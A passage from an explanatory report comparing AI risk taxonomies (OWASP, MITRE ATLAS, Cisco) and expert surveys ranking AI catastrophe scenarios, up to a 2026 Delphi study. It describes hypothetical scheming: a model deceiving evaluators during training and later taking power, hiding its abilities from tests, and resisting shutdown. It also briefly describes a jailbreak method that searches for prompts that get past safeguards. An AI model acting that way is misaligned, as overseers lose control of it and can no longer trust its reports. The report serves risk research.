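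The ten risks also overlap. Prompt injection can make an application reveal confidential data, so a single attack can belong under both of the top two entries. A developer can still use the list to decide what to check first, but adding up the expected harm of its entries would count some harm twice.

Many of the people behind the OWASP list sell security products. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) welcomed four new commercial sponsors in its September announcement, and Palo Alto Networks described itself as a contributor to the list. Such companies see many attacks and know a lot about them, but they also benefit when customers worry about the risks their products address. Zenity, a security company that backs the OWASP list, also worked with MITRE on ATLAS's techniques for AI agents, so agreement between the two lists is weaker evidence than agreement between independent lists would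 be.

OWASP has a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, in which a model plans and takes actions through tools, and has cross-referenced it with the language-model list. The 75% and 25% weights apply to the language-model list, so they don't show that incident data support the order of the agentic one. Excessive agency has risen to third place on the language-model list, which brings the subjects of the two lists closer together. Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury calls excessive agency the risk on which expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly.

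### What the lists leave out

Most entries in ATLAS and the language-model Top 10 describe something an outsider does to an AI system, so they can leave out other causes of a failure. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations with the public. Users fed it coordinated abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day. CyberDefenders describes the ATLAS case as data poisoning, an attack on the data a model learns from. Letting strangers supply the training material was also a design mistake by Microsoft, but a catalogue of attackers' techniques has no natural place to record it.

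Misinformation and excessive agency are partial exceptions, since an application can give wrong advice or delete the wrong files without any attacker. These failures are mostly what Shah and colleagues call mistakes, and neither entry is about a system with aims of its own. Still, OWASP's advice on excessive agency, to give agents fewer tools and narrower permissions, would also limit what a misaligned agent could do.

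Researchers at Polytechnique Montréal looked more systematically for threats missing from ATLAS. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) collected 93 threats to machine-learning systems: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reports of harm involving AI) and 55 from peer-reviewed papers. They also examined 854 software repositories for known flaws. The threats they report as missing from ATLAS include stealing a commercial language model by querying it and extracting private data that a model has memorised. They also describe an attack that repeatedly asks a model to compare candidate prompts and uses its answers to find one that gets past its safeguards.

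So ATLAS had gaps even in its own subject, although MITRE has added many techniques since. More than half of the 93 threats come from the research literature, where a threat can appear because it is possible or interesting rather than common. The details also need checking, because the researchers used a language model to extract threats from over 300 articles. Their introduction also wrongly lists GPT-2, a language model built as a transformer, as a convolutional neural network, a design used mainly for images.

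Foundjem and colleagues define a threat as something that exploits a vulnerability to damage or destroy an asset, and they divide threats into those from insiders and those from outsiders. Even a complete search using this definition would mostly find more attacks, so it could not show how many failures that involve no attacker are missing from the catalogues.

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, December 2025) rates the main lists on seven criteria. ATLAS gets a "yes" for AI security, a "partial" on two criteria and a "no" on the other four, which include harmful content and systems with several agents or tools. OWASP does slightly better, with three partials and three noes. Cisco, which sells security products, gives its own framework a "yes" on all seven.

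Cisco chose the seven points, and they match what it set out to build, so the perfect score shows little. At least one rating also seems harsh. In September 2025, MITRE added techniques to ATLAS for poisoning an agent's memory and stealing data through its tools, but three months later Cisco still gave ATLAS a "no" for agents and tools. The rating for harmful content is easier to accept, because a catalogue of attackers' techniques would not cover a model that produces toxic text on its own.

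Cisco's framework is broader but has a similar limit. Chang and colleagues define AI safety to include alignment with human values, but their safety section consists of 25 categories of harmful content. They group the technical threats under 19 objectives, which they describe as attackers' goals. The framework has no obvious place for a system that pursues unintended aims without being attacked or producing harmful content.

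### Extending the lists to harm done with AI

Attackers can also use AI models against other people or systems. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, calls these attacks "effect on world" and attacks on a model itself "effect on model". It recommends expanding ATLAS to cover attacks on models properly and creating a common taxonomy for attacks that use them. Both would draw on real incidents and on what research suggests is possible.

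They also recommended that whoever runs such a database consider limiting public access, because the entries could help attackers. A public description of how people misuse a model to make a pathogen is much more dangerous than a note that intruders run ipconfig.exe. But if access were restricted, outside researchers could not check the entries against their sources, as they can with most of ATT&CK, and small developers might never see the entries.

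Cyberattacks are the easiest place to start because MITRE's ATT&CK already names the techniques. Guru and colleagues at Anthropic classified AI-assisted attacks from 832 accounts that the company had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports that 67% of the accounts used AI to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malicious software, and 6.5% used it to move around inside a compromised network. The least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so counting techniques did little to distinguish them. Anthropic concluded that ATT&CK does not fully capture what makes AI-enabled attackers dangerous, such as using AI to link many stages of an attack. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and could study in detail. MITRE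 added AI-enabled techniques to ATT&CK in October 2026.

Biological weapons and other kinds of misuse have no such catalogue to build on, and some harms have no attacker. In a summary table, Ee and colleagues give the limitation of their approach as "Exclusively focused on adversarial actors." They would begin instead with a list of the safety work that every developer should do, such as governance and protection against insiders, because it helps against both known and unknown threats. They admit that it can be hard to set priorities with such a list or to check which threats it covers, the two purposes of a ranking of scenarios.

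A catalogue based on ATT&CK can also treat the AI system itself as the adversary. Google DeepMind published one in July 2026, a taxonomy of hypothetical rogue AI behaviour.

### Why a proposed taxonomy is not yet a consensus list

A taxonomy published by one organisation becomes a consensus list only if others adopt its terms, report their own cases under them and get errors corrected. ATT&CK has many outside contributors, and competing companies describe attacks in its terms. ATLAS, with sixteen corporate contributors, has partly achieved this, but Cisco still built its own framework. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also has a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. On 9 November it released a new draft, now with a focus on agents, and invited comments until 18 December (NIST, 2026). OWASP has published a useful "crosswalk" to help organisations connect its guidance with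 other frameworks, which would hardly be necessary if everyone used the same list.

Agreement is harder to reach for behaviour that is still hypothetical. A good report of an intrusion can settle whether attackers use a technique. But analysts who disagree about whether a future AI system would hide its abilities from its developers may have only arguments and laboratory tests, and one of them can reasonably doubt that the tests resemble real use. A list of hypothetical behaviours can borrow ATT&CK's format, but it lacks the incident reports that made people trust ATT&CK. Analysts who agree on a name for a behaviour could still disagree by a factor of ten about its probability.

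## Safety researchers' attempts to agree on the main catastrophe scenario

Catalogues of attacks are based on things people have done or demonstrated, but nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so safety researchers had to compare opinions about which kind to prepare for. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked researchers in the field how an AI catastrophe would most likely happen. Two years later, a team at Google DeepMind reviewed the published accounts and looked for one that all its members found plausible. Both projects predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

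### The five scenarios of the 2020 survey

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed 135 researchers, most of them at leading organisations for AI safety and governance, and received 75 replies. They asked each researcher to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, and to give a probability to each of five scenarios and to "other scenarios".

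| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to take over the world |
| Influence-seeking AI | Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and they fail catastrophically once they are capable enough |
| Easily measured goals | AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future |
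| War | People fight a war that would not have been an existential catastrophe without developments in AI |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war |

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett chose these five scenarios because earlier discussions had featured them most. The first comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, though they later regretted the label because the book describes many scenarios. Influence-seeking AI and easily measured goals come from the two halves of *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who doubted that a malicious AI would suddenly overpower everyone.

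In the easily measured goals scenario, a machine-learning system can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and counting which ones work. It can't learn in the same way whether Alice would help create the society Bob wants, because nobody can measure that quickly. Christiano expects AI to make companies better at raising profits and police forces better at reducing reported crime, but eventually mostly by manipulating customers and suppressing complaints. For a while people notice these problems and choose better measures, but the system becomes too complex for them to correct. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

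Influence-seeking AI results from training, which searches through a huge number of possible behaviours for those that score well. A system that seeks influence would score well too, because pleasing its developers is a good way to gain influence while they are in charge. If developers then give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best strategy for all systems. Once people depend on such systems, a war, natural disaster or cyberattack could set off a series of failures from which people can't recover.

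Christiano didn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. They could be common because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, and far fewer match what its developers intended. But training changes a system gradually, so it might learn roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough to gain anything by scheming.

Researchers would need different failure cases for the two halves of the essay. For the half about easily measured goals, they could test whether a method helps people judge results that are hard to measure. For the half about influence-seeking AI, they would have to test whether the method exposes a system that behaves well only to pass tests.

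### Why equal medians did not mean agreement

The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other scenarios". Although the five medians were similar, most respondents did not consider the five scenarios about equally likely. Of the respondents, 96% gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, and 64% gave 10% or less to at least three. Every scenario also had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more.

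An invented example with three researchers and three scenarios shows how this can happen:

| Scenario | Ana | Ben | Carla | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 80% | 10% |

All three medians are the same, although each researcher considers one scenario eight times as likely as either of the others. The medians also add up to only 30%. Similarly, in the survey, superintelligence, influence-seeking AI and easily measured goals each had a median of at most 12.5%, for a sum of at most 37.5%. But when Clarke, Carlier and Schuett first added up each respondent's three probabilities, the median total was 50%.

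They also calculated how far answers were from the mean on average. For Superintelligence the distance was 13 percentage points, and across all the options it ranged from 9 to 18. They compared this with an extreme case, in which respondents split evenly into six camps and each camp is certain of a different option. The mean for every option would then be 16.7%. One sixth of the respondents would be 83.3 points away from it and the rest 16.7 points away:

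(1/6 × 83.3) + (5/6 × 16.7) ≈ 28 points

The spread for Superintelligence was nearly half of what total disagreement among six equal camps would produce. But the respondents did not form neat camps, since their answers on different scenarios were only weakly correlated.

Most respondents also had little confidence in their own answers. The median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers selected at random) to 6 (probabilities as certain as those of a fair die). The option with the highest median probability was "other scenarios". Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up. Developers can't test a method against scenarios that nobody has described, which is also the problem with Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category.

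### What the probabilities leave out

The survey's probabilities were conditional on AI having caused an existential catastrophe. If two researchers both give misuse a 12% probability, but one puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 50% and the other at 1%, their overall probabilities of catastrophic misuse are 6% and 0.12%.

Conditional probabilities can still be enough for choosing between two safety methods. Let P be the probability of an AI catastrophe, S its severity, c a scenario's share of P, and r the share of that scenario's harm that a method removes. If all the catastrophes are equally bad, then

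value of a method = P × S × Σ (c × r)

P and S are the same for every method, so people can disagree about both and still prefer the same method. But they have to consider P if they want to compare work on catastrophes with work on, say, fraud. The survey's catastrophes also differ in severity, since one involves extinction and another the loss of "some" influence over the future.

Researchers disagreed about each scenario's share of the total risk by enough to affect which safety method they would choose. For Superintelligence, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. Suppose two researchers are at opposite ends of that range, so neither holds an unusual view, and both give misuse 10%. A method that halves the risk from misuse would remove 5% of the total risk by either researcher's estimate. A method that halves the risk from Superintelligence would remove 2.5% by the lower estimate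 and 10% by the higher one, so the two researchers would choose different methods.

### Overlap between the scenarios

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett tried to keep respondents from counting the same catastrophe under two scenarios. A catastrophe caused by easily measured goals did not count under that scenario if the superintelligence or influence-seeking AI scenario also occurred. These boundaries are hard to apply. Christiano saw no clean line between a measure that breaks down completely and a system that was never pursuing it. He also expected influence-seeking systems to cause a collapse at a time of weakness, such as a conflict between states. One respondent might classify such a collapse as war and another as influence-seeking AI.

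Some alignment researchers doubt that AI systems pursuing easily measured goals could cause an existential catastrophe without also seeking power. They argue that people could depend on flawed AI systems and still repair them, much as YouTube changed a recommendation system that originally maximised clicks. The damage would become permanent only if the systems resisted correction, which would itself be a form of power-seeking. Others reply that competition could be enough to make the damage permanent. If AI systems that deceive people make more money, companies will use more of them, whether or not any system plans to gain power.

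This dispute affects the ranking because the near tie between the five scenarios depends partly on how finely they are divided. If Superintelligence, influence-seeking AI and easily measured goals are three versions of one scenario, misaligned AI taking control, then that scenario has a median of 50%, compared with 10% to 12.5% for war and misuse. Dividing misuse into attacks by terrorists, companies and governments would likewise make each part look less likely. Christiano acknowledges a version of this problem: "Any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely."

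Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote that the survey had several design limitations and that they would do many things differently if they ran it again. They still thought their main findings were sound, and advised readers to treat them as one piece of evidence among many. That seems fair. Overlap between the scenarios may exaggerate the disagreement, since two people who imagine the same future could put it under different headings, but it can't easily explain why someone would give 70% or more to war when the typical answer was about 10%.

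They also considered whether more analysis would help, given that researchers still disagreed after some attempts to settle these questions. They argued that easy progress could still be possible because relatively little work of this kind had been done. Opinions had been changing, with 69% of respondents saying they had lowered their probability for Superintelligence since their first year in the field, perhaps because they had come to expect other scenarios to happen first.

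### DeepMind's 2022 review

In November 2022, eight DeepMind researchers published *Clarifying AI X-risk*, which sorts existing threat models for existential risk from misaligned AI by technical cause and by the path from that cause to catastrophe.

One technical cause is specification gaming, in which developers reward the wrong behaviour during training. For example, a model rewarded for making money may learn to manipulate a market illegally. The other is goal misgeneralisation, in which the system remains competent in situations unlike its training but pursues a goal the developers did not intend. A common analogy is human evolution, which favoured people whose desires led them to have children. With contraception, people could satisfy many of the same desires without having any.

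The catastrophe may come from a single AI system that seeks power because power is useful for almost any goal. It may instead come from complicated interactions between many AI systems that people depend on and can't easily stop.

Five of the threat models, including Christiano's influence-seeking AI, combined specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation with power-seeking. DeepMind's sorting also revealed possible gaps, such as the lack of a published account in which goal misgeneralisation led to catastrophe through interactions between systems. But the boundary between the two causes is somewhat arbitrary. Under the team's definition, a failure counts as specification gaming if just one of a huge number of training examples had the wrong reward, even if that example probably made no difference.

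The team then asked which threat model would most likely be behind an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, if one occurred. Its answer also combined both causes with power-seeking, and the closest published account was by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The companion post, *Threat Model Literature Review*, summarises Cotra's account. She assumes that AI companies race to build powerful models and take only basic precautions, and that human feedback on many different tasks is enough to train a model that can advance science.

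In one scenario, a company trains a model called Alex. Human evaluators reward Alex for being useful and appearing safe, and it becomes a creative planner with long-term goals. It also learns that it is a model in training and how its evaluators think. Alex can then get more reward by deceiving them than by being honest, so it acts cooperative while people are in control. The company later deploys many copies of Alex to do research. As human control weakens, the copies have reasons to take power and stop anyone from taking it back.

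Splitting a catastrophe scenario into steps helps researchers test for it. For example, they can check whether a current model can detect when it is being tested, without waiting to see whether it would take power. However, a model that appears unable to detect tests may be hiding that ability.

Breaking a scenario into steps also lets someone estimate its probability piece by piece. Joseph Carlsmith, whose report is among the five, divided the argument for catastrophe from power-seeking AI into six claims. He multiplied their probabilities and got about 5% by 2070, then added a couple of percentage points for scenarios outside his assumptions. *Threat Model Literature Review* points out that this method may give too low a result, because people hesitate to give any claim a probability near 100%. If all six claims were true and a cautious reader gave each one 95%, the product would be only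 74%.

### Agreement within one team

DeepMind concluded that alignment researchers may agree more than their disputes suggest, at least about where the risk comes from. The researchers still disagreed about how hard the problem was and what would count as a solution. The published accounts are similar, but this is weaker evidence than agreement across the field would be.

The eight researchers were colleagues who had discussed the question together, so their answers were not independent. One of them, Rohin Shah, had written one of the five threat models in the group that the team favoured. The team had also reviewed only popular writings in which the main source of risk was technical, which excluded war and deliberate misuse before anyone compared probabilities. The 2020 survey covered about a dozen organisations and asked a broader question. Its result is compatible with DeepMind's, because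 a researcher can consider power-seeking the most likely route to catastrophe from misaligned AI and still assign half of the total risk to other scenarios.

A reader of the post also objected that the team's story was needlessly complicated. The reader argued that training a model on human approval already rewards it for misleading the people who judge it, even if it has no long-term plans or desire for power, and so thought that failure from easily measured goals was more plausible. A DeepMind researcher, speaking only for himself, disagreed and guessed odds of 20 to 1 (about 95%) that a catastrophe from misalignment would involve explicit deception.

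The reader was right that each extra assumption makes a story less probable. But a different story with fewer assumptions isn't necessarily more probable, because those assumptions may be unlikely. The DeepMind researcher also had a practical reason for including deception. If a system knows that its behaviour is not what its designers intended, the designers can try to extract that knowledge from it. This is a good reason to work on the scenario, but not evidence that it is likely.

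Confidence in the details also weakened over time. One researcher continued to endorse the team's account and use it in introductory talks, but was unsure whether large language models would be deceptive in this way, and in particular whether they would pursue goals consistently enough.

### From one scenario to two risk areas

By 2025, DeepMind's published safety plan, by Shah and colleagues, no longer centred on one scenario. It is broader than the 2022 review because it covers misuse as well as misalignment. But it leaves out structural risks, which would now include most catastrophes caused by interactions between many systems, one of the two paths in the 2022 review.

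The plan is also limited to systems that match or exceed the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and it leaves new risks from superintelligence to future work. Shah and colleagues gave priority to risks where they could foresee how the necessary abilities might arise, which is a separate criterion from probability and severity.

Some of the five scenarios of 2020 could belong to more than one of the 2025 areas. Influence-seeking AI is clearly misalignment. Easily measured goals could be misalignment if a system knowingly gives its overseers wrong answers whose errors they can't detect, and a structural risk if the harm comes from competition between companies. War could involve misuse by a government or a structural risk such as an arms race.

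### Ngo's coalitions of humans and AIs

Richard Ngo had already proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment in an October 2024 talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, which drew on research he had done at OpenAI. He argued that people will misuse AI agents mostly by telling them to do something on their own. An agent that a criminal sends to break into a company may then act much like one that decides to break in by itself, and the two cases differ mainly in how they start.

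He thought defenders would do much of the same technical work whether the threat came from people or from the model itself. A company that monitors its users for misuse needs much of the same equipment to monitor its models. An attacker can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model suddenly behave differently, and a deceptive model might also change its behaviour when it sees an opportunity. In both cases, researchers are looking for rare inputs that radically change the model's behaviour.

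Ngo would instead look for a "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs trying to gain power illegitimately, such as a terrorist group or a law-breaking corporation. He believes defenders usually don't need to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge.

Ngo thinks the size of the coalition matters more. For example, someone who worries about terrorists making biological weapons may want to keep powerful models from the public. But he thinks states probably make the worst biological weapons, and they will have powerful AI whether or not anyone publishes it. Someone who worries about states might therefore prefer open models, because others could use them for defence. So two people could agree that misuse is the most important risk, and that biological weapons are the most important kind, and still support opposite policies.

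The proposal handles mixed cases well, and it fits the finding in *Constitutional adapters* that one method can help against both misuse and misalignment. But the distinction between the two is still useful for some methods. Training a model to refuse a terrorist's request may work well if the model has really adopted the rule, but it protects much less against a model that only pretends to have adopted it.

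Ngo's definition also requires somebody to be trying to gain power. Scenarios about easily measured goals may involve no such attempt, and accidents certainly don't. People will also disagree about which government uses of power are illegitimate. Ngo said he had no clear classification of coalitions, and he didn't estimate how likely each kind was. Under his definition, most of the 2020 scenarios could count as misaligned coalitions. That category would then clearly rank first, but developers would still have to decide which coalitions to test their methods against.

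### Why experts still disagree

The 2020 respondents all worked in or near AI safety or governance. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed a wider group. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had written machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses. P(doom) is the overall probability of an AI catastrophe, the P in the formula above. According to Field, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers it effectively zero. In an earlier survey of thousands of researchers by the research group AI Impacts, about 40% put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%.

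Field asked respondents how much they agreed with nine statements and found two groups of related beliefs. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

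| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

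The last three columns show average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5. The groups differ much more about whether people could turn a system off than about whether it would try to preserve itself. This matters for ranking scenarios because someone who believes the off switch will work will give little weight to any scenario in which AI takes control, though they may still worry about AI for other reasons. One respondent considered "evil corporations" using AI unethically a more pressing risk than evil AI, and another was more concerned about slow harms to society such as fake news and inequality.

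Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation. Respondents who knew the term were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated.

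The evidence for this explanation is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article. None of the texts changed their opinions much. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result does not support the idea that better explanations would soon produce agreement.

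Only about 10% of the people invited to take Field's survey replied, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to reply. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the respondents, or about ten people, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme, so their averages could easily be different in another sample. Field also did not ask which catastrophe was most likely, so his results can help explain the 2020 disagreement but can't update the estimates from that year.

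A newer project aims more directly for consensus among researchers. Its first stage is *Solving the Right Problem*, a systematic review of threat models for existential risk by Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute. The organisers write that the field still has no consolidated overview, so researchers and policymakers may be working from different threat models without having examined them. They invite researchers to suggest documents the review has missed. The review should produce a better catalogue of threat models and may show where accounts conflict. To estimate probabilities, the organisers would have to ask experts for their judgments, as the Delphi study of 272 experts on 24 AI risks did.

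## The Delphi study of 272 experts on 24 AI risks

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several anonymous rounds. Between rounds, they see the group's answers and the reasons people gave, and they may revise their answers. Researchers use this method to clear up disagreements that come only from misunderstanding a question, and to stop people from deferring to the most senior participant.

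*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) used the Delphi method to compare 24 AI risks. The core team worked at the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The study was much broader than the 2020 survey of safety researchers because it included everyday harms such as fraud and discrimination. The experts also estimated how likely each harm was, whereas the 2020 respondents had to assume that a catastrophe had already happened.

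### The panel and the three rounds

The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, so the answers predate the AI agent incidents of 2026. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. To qualify, experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial publications on AI governance and risk.

The researchers emailed people from a database they had compiled, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and posted a public form where people could nominate themselves. Of the 826 people they invited through the database and the nominations, 163 completed the survey. About 45% of the experts who named their type of employer worked at universities. Only nine people worked at companies that build the most capable AI, and 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

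Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 163 people rated the lack of transparency in AI systems but only 34 rated environmental harm. In later rounds, they saw charts of the group's answers and the anonymous comments, with summaries written by a language model. The form also filled in each person's earlier answers, which saved time in a very long survey but made it easy to leave those answers alone. An unchanged answer may therefore reflect either conviction or fatigue.

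The researchers also asked who was most vulnerable to each risk and who should deal with it. The panel considered AI users and the general public most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. For these questions, the researchers defined consensus as at least 90% of the answers being within one point of the median. They did not test for consensus on severity, because experts gave a range of probabilities instead of a single rating. The severity results are therefore averages, and Saeri and colleagues do not claim that the panel agreed on them.

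### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The 24 risks come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of 1,725 risks collected from 74 published frameworks. Its compilers, led by Peter Slattery, who was also on the Delphi study's core team, found that most of these risks fit into 24 categories, which they grouped into seven domains. The domains include discrimination, privacy, misuse by malicious people, social and economic harm, and failures of AI systems themselves. The Repository also classifies the risks separately by cause, because the frameworks were too different to combine into a single scheme.

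Saeri and colleagues set out to rank the risks in this taxonomy. They chose its categories because it was the most comprehensive synthesis when they designed the study, and the alternatives were narrower or designed for particular regulations.

### Five levels of harm

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely each level was over the next five years. MIT FutureTech has published the full scale, which defines the levels for ten kinds of harm. Three of them are shown here:

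| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
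| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Global collapse of democracy, or permanent authoritarian rule |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the instructions were to use the highest level that any of them reached.

Experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept this description short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP, would influence the answers without meaning much even to experts. As a result, two experts may have imagined very different policies.

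The researchers then averaged the points across experts and calculated a mean severity for each risk. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with 20 points on negligible harm, 30 on minor, 30 on substantial, 15 on severe and 5 on catastrophic:

mean severity = (0.20 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.15 × 4) + (0.05 × 5) = 2.55

### The top five

These risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual:

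| Risk | Mean severity | Probability of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

Dangerous capabilities are abilities of an AI system that could lead to mass harm, such as deceiving people, designing weapons or spreading copies of itself. Competitive dynamics is a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems to get ahead. Power centralisation is the concentration of wealth and control among those who own powerful AI. False information covers only errors that AI systems spread inadvertently, since deliberate disinformation has its own category.

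The top five risks are nearly tied. The first three have the same mean to two decimal places, and the first and fifth differ by only 0.05. An expert could make up that difference by moving 5 of their 100 points up one level.

The confidence intervals for catastrophe also overlap, and all five include every value from 16.9% to 18.1%. These intervals show how much the averages might change if the researchers had surveyed a different sample of similar experts. The risks may still differ even though their intervals overlap. A rough calculation from the published intervals, treating the ratings as independent, puts dangerous capabilities 8.7 percentage points above false information, plus or minus about 6.6 points. The panel probably considered dangerous capabilities more likely to be catastrophic than false information. But dangerous capabilities are only half a point above weapons and cyberattacks,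 well within the margin of about 8 points. A proper test would compare the answers of people who rated both risks.

The 21.5% is the average number of points, out of 100, that experts put on the catastrophic level. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive page of results, wrongly describes such figures as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic". An average of 20% could mean that one expert in five put all 100 points on catastrophe and the others put none, or that every expert put 20 points there.

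As in the 2020 survey, similar averages can hide large disagreements. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about extreme outcomes. The experts' estimates of expected harm tended to be around the "substantial" level, but they differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe. They disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, which have no base rate, than about risks such as cybercrime, where past losses offer some guidance.

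### How the order depends on the measure

Misalignment is not among the top five risks by mean severity. Experts put its probability of catastrophe at about 17%, compared with 12.8% for false information, but its mean severity was lower because the mean also depends on how they distributed the remaining probability among the other severity levels.

In an invented example, risk F has 10 points on minor harm, 40 on substantial, 40 on severe and 10 on catastrophic. Risk M has 10 on negligible harm, 20 on minor, 30 on substantial, 20 on severe and 20 on catastrophic. On a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), the mean is 3.5 for F and 3.2 for M, so F ranks higher, even though M is twice as likely to be catastrophic.

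Converting the levels to money reverses the order of the two risks. Suppose a substantial loss is $10 million, a severe one $1 billion and a catastrophic one $1 trillion, all within the study's ranges. The expected loss is then about $100 billion for F and $200 billion for M. Nearly all of it comes from the catastrophic level, and F's 40 points on severe harm add only $0.4 billion. By contrast, on the 1-to-5 scale a catastrophe counts for only a quarter more than a severe loss.

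For someone who wants to reduce expected harm, the probability of catastrophe is therefore a better guide than mean severity. It is still rough, because "catastrophic" covers everything from a loss of $100 billion to human extinction. The interactive page sorts risks by this probability by default, while the paper's list of the five most severe risks uses mean severity.

The estimated probabilities of catastrophe with pragmatic mitigations give a different list again. So do the answers to a question in which every expert saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most.

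| Place | Mean severity, business as usual | Probability of catastrophe, with mitigations | Share of experts naming it a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dangerous capabilities (3.49) | Dangerous capabilities (12%) | Weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) |
| 2 | Competitive dynamics (3.49) | Weapons and cyberattacks (12%) | Power centralisation (23.5%) |
| 3 | Weapons and cyberattacks (3.49) | Environmental harm (12%) | Disinformation and influence (22.1%) |
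| 4 | Power centralisation (3.47) | Inequality and unemployment (11%) | Loss of consensus reality (21.6%) |
| 5 | False information (3.44) | Power centralisation (11%) | Dangerous capabilities (21.6%) |

Only dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralisation are in all three columns. This overlap is a more robust result than the order of any one column. Competitive dynamics drops out of the second column because experts thought mitigations would reduce its probability of catastrophe from 16.6% to 7%. Environmental harm enters that column because its probability fell only from 17% to 12%, according to PPC Land.

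The third column shows that the experts' concerns had little in common. If everyone had chosen three risks at random, each risk would have been on 12.5% of the lists. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was on just over a quarter of them.

Overreliance on AI was the eighth most common concern but ranked only 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have chosen risks outside their expertise because those risks were prominent, or that they cared about harms the severity scale didn't capture. The comments give some support to the second explanation. One expert feared that people would gradually lose the habit of judging things for themselves, which would affect how they assess truth and responsibility. None of the ten kinds of harm on the scale clearly covers this loss.

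### Deaths, money and rights on one scale

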